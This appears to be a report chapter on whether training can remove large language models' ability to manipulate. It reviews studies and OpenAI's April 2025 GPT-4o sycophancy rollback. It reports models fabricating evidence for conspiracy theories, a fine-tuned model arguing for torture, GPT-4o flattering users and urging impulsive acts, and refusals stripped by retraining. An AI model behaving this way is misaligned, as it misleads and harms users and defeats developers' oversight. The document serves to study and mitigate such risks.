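In a smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which training works. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had already been weakened and trained it in three stages, first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim to make the model more likely to produce the more persuasive one.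 In the experiment, 835 Americans gave their opinions on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, before and after reading a short text on each.

| Source of the text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

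The researchers report differences between groups as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, the standard deviation. For the effect of training on persuasive arguments, the spread was about 0.254:

d = (0.178 - 0.103) / 0.254 = 0.30

The effect is fairly small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a reader of the persuasion-trained model's texts would have changed their mind more than a reader of the conspiracy-trained model's texts about 58% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

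Preference optimisation added a d of 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with about 175 people in each group, the results were also consistent with a true gain of 0.2, and Dalmiere and colleagues say they haven't shown the two models to be equivalent. They took the preference pairs from the same set of arguments as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

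Supervised training worked for Dalmiere and colleagues but not for Hackenburg and colleagues. One likely reason is that a model just trained on conspiracy websites may argue badly, so good examples can improve it a lot, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' study is also larger and more reliable, since Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister theirs and their data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which is odd given other research and suggests that having people read a short passage is a poor way to detect what a model can do.

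### What safety training leaves in place

Companies safety-train their commercial models before release, but the models are still very persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, conversations with four of these models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. None of the models refused the task. This is weak evidence for the second step of the argument, because developers mostly allow ordinary political persuasion and had no reason to train it away.

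A better test compares the same model with and without its safeguards on a task that a developer might want to prevent. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. When arguing for the theory, a version with nearly all safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The standard version raised it by 11.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

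OpenAI's safety training thus did little to weaken GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. It also did not make the model unwilling to promote them, since the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. To find out whether training that produces refusals also reduces ability, researchers would have to start with a model that normally refuses.

GPT-5.2 would be a good model for testing whether fine-tuning removes the ability to manipulate. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. GPT-5.2 has therefore plainly kept its general persuasive skills,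 but the researchers didn't remove its safeguards, so they can't say how well it would argue for a conspiracy theory.

Anthropic's own tests have a similar gap. Its latest models refused nearly every task in simulated influence operations, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half when it tested them without safeguards. The finished models probably kept the ability that these less restricted versions showed, since the versions are so similar, but the tests don't establish that.

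Fine-tuning can also reduce ability, so the second step is only a tendency. The courtroom models trained with penalties were less persuasive than those trained without them. A developer could also reply that an ability does no harm if nobody can use it. This is a good reply if the model runs only on the company's own servers and its refusals withstand clever instructions and any later training.

### How later training changes behaviour

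Businesses often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and developers keep training their own models between releases. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless training of this kind could make a model argue for harmful things without being asked.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, on arguments about 56 uncontroversial claims, after removing 280 arguments written to deceive. They then ran the Attempt to Persuade evaluation without its instruction to persuade.

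| Statements | Replies that argued for them, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial views | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

In one conversation, the simulated user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong. The original model agreed, but the fine-tuned model called this view "deeply troubling" and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others. Nothing in its new training data recommended violence. It had apparently learned to take a side and argue against the user, and it did so even when the user was obviously right.

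The rise for conspiracy theories is large, but the levels are hard to believe. The original model probably doesn't try to convert users to conspiracy theories in almost a quarter of ordinary conversations, so the model judge may have counted replies that considered a theory without arguing for it. No human checked the judge's labels. The 4% for plainly harmful acts is four statements out of 100, from one model, one dataset and one training run. The result is a good reason for a company to test a sales model on harmful topics after fine-tuning it, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the problem occurs.

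Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about medicine, general knowledge and false claims. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it also widened when the user expressed sadness.

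Two of the models also went through the same training with cold, blunt replies. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to be responsible, rather than fine-tuning in general.

When a warm model agrees with a sad user's mistake, it leaves the user with a false belief at a moment when they are easy to influence, and the user has more reason to trust a warm model. This isn't necessarily manipulation, and nobody gave the warm models a goal to pursue. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals on a standard test, so a developer that checked only refusals after making its companion chatbot friendlier would miss the change.

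These changes were accidents. People who set out to remove a model's refusals by retraining it can often succeed.

### What a developer could remove

If persuasion and explanation rely on mostly the same skills, a developer that weakened a model's ability to persuade would probably also damage its ability to explain. The developer might still remove something narrower, most obviously false claims.

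The methods that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one experiment, the share fell from 70% to 56%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, using about 22 claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

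The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But supervised training on successful conversations also suggests that inaccuracy isn't needed for persuasion, since it made the models' claims about 5 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. A developer could therefore probably train a model to stick to the truth about taxes or housing without making it less persuasive, because both sides of such debates have plenty of true facts to use.

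Fewer true facts support a conspiracy theory than contradict it, so having to be honest should weaken arguments for the theory more than arguments against it. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

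This was an instruction, which a hostile user would leave out. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a developer can build something similar into a model. When it was told to promote a conspiracy and allowed to lie, only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

An argument can mislead even if every claim in it is true. When GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy theory under the truthfulness instruction, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out context, which is known as paltering. Cheng and You study a related idea from economics, Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational listener only by controlling what information the listener gets.

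For example, suppose a used-car dealer has 100 cars, 30 of them sound, and buyers will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If buyers learn nothing, the chance is 30% and he sells none. If he commissions a strict inspection that only sound cars pass, he sells 30. But he can choose a lenient inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the faulty ones. A car that passes is then 50% likely to be sound, so he sells 60. This works even if buyers know how lenient the inspection is, and he tells them nothing false.

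A fine-tuning team can't remove the ability to manipulate by teaching a model to avoid false sentences. It would have to train the model on the impression that the whole conversation leaves, which is harder to score. Weakening the underlying skill would be worse, because a model that couldn't select relevant facts or answer objections would teach poorly and couldn't talk anyone out of a conspiracy theory.

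Fabrication, hidden goals, arguments for harmful ends, and tactics such as guilt and false urgency are more realistic targets for fine-tuning. A model that avoided all of these would still be a strong persuader, and guilt and false urgency are only weakly linked to how far people change their minds.

### Unlearning and changes inside the model

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or an ability, whereas ordinary safety training teaches it to decline. Unlearning is easiest to apply to specialised information, such as the steps for making a pathogen, because most users never need it. Manipulation doesn't depend on a comparable set of facts. A chatbot needs to know that people hurry to meet deadlines both to invent a false one and to remind a customer of a real one. A model that lost its understanding of gaslighting might also fail to recognise it when a user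 described her husband doing it.

Another approach is to change a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In activation steering, researchers look for a direction in these numbers that goes with some trait, then push the model along it while it writes:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The method leaves the parameters alone. A positive strength should bring out more of the trait, and a negative one should suppress it.

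Chang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They separately steered it along a direction built from 36 pairs of examples with and without attempts at persuasion. The first three directions produced the expected personalities, but none of the four reliably changed how often the model tried to persuade people unprompted, and in several categories the rate fell slightly. The model never argued for a plainly harmful act, however they steered it.

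If persuasion corresponded to a single direction, the one built from examples of persuasion should have had a clear effect. It didn't, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce manipulation by adjusting one direction. But the researchers were trying to increase persuasion, in one small model, and they measured persuasion attempts of any kind without separating fair arguments from manipulative ones, so their experiment doesn't settle whether steering could reduce manipulation.

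A good test of either method would measure how well the same model manipulates and how well it explains things honestly, before and after the change, preferably with human listeners. The researchers would then give the model further ordinary training and measure both again. If manipulation stayed low and honest explanation stayed good, that would be evidence against the ability argument. Chang and colleagues' study doesn't include this test, and a lower score on a refusal test can't substitute for it.

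### Models with public weights

Once a model's weights are public, the only protection left in downloaded copies is the model's refusals, which retraining can undo. The developer can't recall those copies. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning and correct the model if later training went wrong.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore ask how persuasive others could make it. Its refusal rate is a poor measure of that. Testing the model as released isn't enough either, because Llama 3.1 8B moved opinion by about 6 points on its own and about 9 with Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model. The researchers point out that people with limited computing power could use such methods and avoid the largest companies' safeguards.

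The extra danger from any one release may still be modest, because several capable public models already exist and a propagandist with a downloaded model would have to find people willing to have a long political argument with a chatbot. Public weights also have benefits, since most of the training experiments described here required them.

If developers can't remove the ability, some of the protection has to come from other measures. After GPT-4o without safeguards had raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had a second copy of the model correct its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly what the first model had said and had it corrected immediately. Someone who meets a manipulative chatbot online is unlikely to get such a prompt or well-informed correction.

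## How policy teams and fine-tuning teams work together

A rule against manipulation has no effect on a model until somebody turns it into examples or scores, and each example or score requires a judgement about what the rule means. At a large developer, a policy team usually writes the rule and a fine-tuning team does the training. If the policy team leaves a point open, a contractor labelling replies or an engineer setting a reward will settle it, perhaps without noticing.

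### One rule from draft to monitoring

Suppose a developer wants to train its model to follow the rule "do not exploit a person's fear to change their vote". This example is invented, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described versions of many of the steps involved.

The policy team drafts the rule by working through borderline cases. For example, in a local election, Candidate Y plans to close the town's emergency department, which would leave the nearest one 40 minutes away. Candidate X would keep it open. X's campaign asks the model for a leaflet that mentions the 40 minutes, which seems fair. Another user, Helen, has told the model that her husband has had two heart attacks, and asks which candidate would lower her taxes. A reply that kept bringing up her husband's heart condition would be unfair, even if everything in it were true.

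The fine-tuning team should comment on the draft, because it will have to find people or models who can apply the rule. These labellers may find "exploit" difficult to apply, because it suggests an intention they can't see in a reply. The two teams might agree on a version that labellers can check: a reply breaks the rule if it links a vote to a danger it invents or exaggerates, or to a private fear the voter didn't ask about.

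The policy team then writes a labelling guide. The fine-tuning team supplies replies from the current model, so the guide covers mistakes the model really makes.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leaflet for all voters gives the 40-minute journey | Acceptable | The danger is real and the leaflet states it accurately |
| A leaflet tells parents that their children will die in ambulances if Y wins | Manipulative | It presents a remote possibility as a certainty |
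| Helen asks about taxes, and the model brings up her husband's heart | Manipulative | It uses a private fear that she didn't ask about |
| Helen asks who would be better for her husband's care, and the model gives the journey time and Y's plan for more ambulances | Acceptable | It answers her question and includes the reassuring fact |
| A lesson for teenagers explains how election leaflets use fear | Acceptable | It doesn't try to change anyone's vote |

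The policy team and outside election specialists write a few dozen training prompts, and the fine-tuning team uses a model to produce thousands of variations. Each manipulative request needs a similar but legitimate counterpart. For example, the teams could pair "scare pensioners off voting for Y" with "tell pensioners what Y's plan means for their hospital". They also have to swap the candidates in half of the examples, or the model being fine-tuned could learn that only one side's campaign is suspect.

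The fine-tuning team chooses whether to train with demonstrations or a reward, but the size of a penalty is partly a policy decision. Suppose the model loses 4 points for a manipulative reply and 1 for a needless refusal. If p is the probability that helping with a request would be manipulative, the model loses 4p points on average by helping and 1 - p by refusing. The two are equal when p is 20%, so training favours refusal above that threshold. If an engineer raised the manipulation penalty from 4 to 9, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the model would refuse more honest campaigners even though the rule hadn't changed. The policy team should therefore decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one manipulative reply.

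People who haven't seen the training prompts should write the tests, which the fine-tuning team keeps out of the training data. The policy team sets the pass marks for harmful and legitimate requests. A model can get a perfect score and still mishandle some requests outside the test. For example, Anthropic's election tests include 300 harmful requests, and a model that mishandled 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

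A person or committee outside the two teams should then decide whether to release the model. They need the test scores, the testers' written impressions and a list of known failures. It also helps if everyone agrees beforehand which results would stop the release, because it's harder to hold back a model that has just done well on everything else.

After release, enforcement staff look for cases the policy team didn't anticipate. They might find that a campaign asked the model for 200 accurate stories about slow ambulances and sent voters one a day. Each story would be acceptable under the guide, but together they make a rare event seem common. Staff might also find that the model refused to help a patients' group that opposed the closure. In either case, the policy team has to reconsider the rule, and the fine-tuning team needs new examples.

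### When labellers disagree

The first version of the rule, which used the word "exploit", would have produced poor training data. Suppose two labellers separately apply it to the same 100 replies.

| | Labeller B: manipulative | Labeller B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A: manipulative | 20 | 8 |
| Labeller A: acceptable | 7 | 65 |

They agree on 85 replies, which sounds good. But A marks 28 replies manipulative and B marks 27, so they would agree on about 60% by chance (0.28 × 0.27 + 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.601). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is:

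kappa = (0.85 - 0.601) / (1 - 0.601) = 0.62

Because the sample has only 100 replies, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.45 to 0.80. The disagreement is also concentrated in the replies that matter most for training. The labellers agreed on only 20 of the 35 replies that at least one of them marked manipulative.

The disputed replies split almost evenly, 8 to 7, between those that only A marked and those that only B marked. If B were simply more lenient, A alone would have marked almost all of them. Perhaps A objects to any use of a private fear, while B objects to alarming language even when it's accurate. A manager who checked only how often each of them used the label, 28% and 27%, would miss this disagreement.

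Suppose the developer now has each of them label half of a large training set. B will label a leaflet with accurate but alarming language as manipulative, while A will label it as acceptable. A classifier trained on these labels will give such leaflets a probability near 0.5 of being manipulative, so a reward based on it will barely distinguish them from anything else. More data would average out occasional slips of attention but not this kind of disagreement, because the extra labels would contain the same contradiction.

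The policy team can remedy this by reading the 15 disputed replies, deciding how each should be labelled, and adding the reasons to the guide. If the labellers then disagreed on only 5 replies in a new batch of 100, with about the same share of manipulative ones, kappa would rise to about 0.87. But labellers can agree perfectly on a bad rule. If the rule were to mark every mention of death as manipulative, kappa might be close to 1, and the model would learn not to tell voters about ambulance delays.

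OpenAI applies a similar standard when it writes the Model Spec. It wants a reader to be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rules. It allows for judgement calls in borderline cases, which could include many replies involving persuasion.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

The companies organise the writing of rules differently. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team designs the Usage Policy. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy), and manipulation could plausibly involve any of them. Anthropic's job advert for a *Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion* makes one person the "policy owner"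 for a range of persuasion risks, including election integrity and fraud.

OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely. A single owner makes daily work easier because labellers who disagree about a leaflet know whom to ask, but a wide group is more likely to include someone who notices that a rule treats honest campaigners badly.

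Anthropic gives the clearest description of how policy and fine-tuning teams connect rules to training. Its Safeguards staff and fine-tuning teams discuss how Claude should behave, which helps them decide which traits to train. When tests or monitoring turn up harmful replies, the teams can update the reward models used in training or change the system prompt of a model already in use. A new system prompt works quickly but protects only the products that use it, while a new reward model has no effect until the company trains with it.

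Outside experts also influence the training. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, on how models should respond to people who talk about self-harm. Safeguards staff passed what they learned to the training team so that Claude would answer more carefully instead of refusing to engage or misreading what the person meant. A voter who is frightened about her husband's care needs a similarly careful answer, since a refusal would leave her without information she has good reason to want.

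Companies sometimes act on expert advice without further training. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic tested Claude with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when the model might give outdated information. The company responded with a banner that sent people to a voting information site. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* lists fine-tuning, policy updates and better tools among the possible responses to what experts and automated tests find. Staff then run the tests again to see whether the change worked. For facts that change after training, such as polling dates, a banner is probably a better solution than fine-tuning.

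OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so some gap between the rules and the training is deliberate. When training accidentally teaches something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec makes sense if a rule proves unworkable, but it could also be a way to excuse a failure, although anyone can compare the published versions. The company measures the gap with a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals, on which newer models do better. It acknowledges that a small part of this improvement comes from judging older models by rules it wrote after training them.

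Google describes a similar sequence, in which internal and external experts help develop its content policies, testers look for violations, and staff fine-tune the models to comply. In 2025, one of Google's teams completed more than 350 exercises in which specialists tried to provoke harmful output. A forum at Google DeepMind reviews and approves model releases, while separate reviews cover the applications built on those models. That separation could matter for persuasion, because a model that passed its review might behave differently in a shopping assistant that a product team has instructed to sell products.

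None of the three accounts includes a labelling guide for manipulation, a figure for how often labellers agree, or the weight given to manipulation in a reward. Anthropic doesn't explain who decides when Safeguards and the fine-tuning teams disagree. Its advert for another role, *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, calls for a "critical bridge" between research, product and safety teams during major releases, which suggests that coordinating them is a substantial job. The advert is better evidence of how Anthropic wants these teams to work together than of how they actually do.

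### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this process is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Much of this was closer to careless agreement than to deliberate persuasion, but encouraging an angry user's bad ideas can still damage that person's judgement.

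OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of users' memories and fresher data. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight, so several small increases could each look harmless but together change which reply wins.

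The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the policy side had done part of its job. But OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The OpenAI tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and those for problems like deception mainly tracked progress. Staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

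OpenAI says that some experienced testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the update made ChatGPT too inclined to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The two accounts may describe different stages of testing, but the *Times* account suggests that the decision-makers had been warned more clearly.

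The update did well on standard tests, however, and the small share of users who tried it liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to return to the chatbot every day. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Approval was weak evidence here because flattery increases it. A trial also reports averages, which can hide serious harm to a small group, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The testers' impressions were more relevant than the ratings, though less precise.

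After the update was released, users complained loudly about its absurd praise. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. These changes worked as an emergency repair, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

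OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing, and it planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some releases. These changes address the main failures, but the tests will help only if someone is willing to delay a popular model because of the results.

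TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, which had roughly 14 researchers, into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after pretraining. There the team could influence rewards before a model was finished, instead of objecting just before a launch. But the people who had warned about the update now reported to the head of the group that trains the models, which could make it harder for them to object.

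Later models are less sycophantic. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. Independent researchers found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the research organisation Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. The cases are serious, but a reported link between long conversations and a death doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death, much less that this one update did.

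### Who should decide what is fair

OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model can't settle such questions by itself, because intelligence doesn't determine which values should take priority when they conflict. It adds that if it trained models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. But its staff already make moral judgements when they write a rule about persuasion. If they bar a model from mentioning Helen's husband unless she asks, they decide how personal a political argument may be for everyone who uses the model.

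In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff argued about emotional manipulation when they looked at Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide companion chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was risky for vulnerable people, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, the company was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults. Either policy may be defensible, but the change shows that the rules for users depend on which view prevails inside the company at the time.

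An outside expert such as a doctor can judge whether a leaflet exaggerates the danger of a 40-minute journey, but has no special authority to decide whether a campaign may mention that danger to someone whose husband is ill. Voters or their representatives have a better claim to decide that, though legislation is slow and the European ban does not cover most everyday persuasion. OpenAI has changed its published Model Spec in response to public feedback, which gives people outside the company some influence, but its staff still approve the final text.

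A reasonable division of work would leave factual questions to specialists and put contested value judgements in a public document that people can challenge. The fine-tuning team shouldn't settle those judgements through its choice of reward. But it needs the power to send back rules that labellers can't apply, because it will usually be the first to discover the problem.

### Pressure to keep users coming back

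A company that depends on people returning to its chatbot has a reason to tolerate flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

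A rise in use is an unreliable sign that a model is helping people. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the attention to return rates by saying that people come back to useful things, which is partly right. Helen would have good reason to leave a chatbot that lectured her every time she asked about an election, and users' complaints persuaded OpenAI to withdraw the April update. But the people who complain about flattery are mostly not the ones who have come to depend on it. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may simply use it more.

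OpenAI has committed to optimising replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A commitment about training rewards alone wouldn't be enough, because companies also choose between trained versions of a model. In April 2025, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, and managers chose among the finalists partly by how users responded. If a company repeatedly picks the version that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever brings them back, even if return rates are never part of a training reward. It would be safer to treat an unexplained rise in return rates as a reason for more testing before release.

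Policy teams face this pressure too. The rule about fear and votes has little effect on a company's business, since few people use a chatbot mainly to get frightening political messages. A rule against charming lonely users could reduce the number who return each day, so product managers have more reason to ask for exceptions.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the published rules and test whether a finished model follows them, but they can't see the labels or the reward weights, and they rarely learn whose objections managers overruled. OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophancy case differed in how much detail they gave. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed planned fixes such as refining training and system prompts, and the software developer Simon Willison criticised it as thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the second, longer account, comparing it to a good engineering report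 on a service outage.

Even that account left out details that Hill and Valentino-DeVries later obtained, such as the Slack channel and the higher return rates of users who tried the update. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Employees can have their own reasons for presenting events a certain way, so their version isn't necessarily right. But without those interviews, the public would have had only the company's account of its mistake. Most training decisions never attract a newspaper investigation.

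*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's framework for severe risks by a member of the research group GovAI, objects that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also leaves open when outside experts will take part and what information they will receive. Google gives outside evaluators and the UK's AI Security Institute early access to some models, which provides a check on the models but doesn't reveal whether a manager overruled a warning.

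Descriptions of how these teams work together also go out of date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* notes that OpenAI has disbanded two teams concerned with alignment and reorganised its safety group. Anthropic's account of how Safeguards works with the fine-tuning teams dates from August 2025, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is still accurate.

Developers could make their work easier to check without publishing their training data. For each major rule on persuasion, they could release the labelling guide, the agreement between labellers, and the test results that would block a launch. An independent auditor could see the internal objections in confidence. Companies may reply that a detailed guide would teach manipulators what they can get away with. That is a fair concern about the exact test prompts, but it's less convincing for the guide itself. In the hospital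 example, a campaign would learn from the guide that it may give the true journey time but may not tell parents that their children will die. Knowing this would help an honest campaign.
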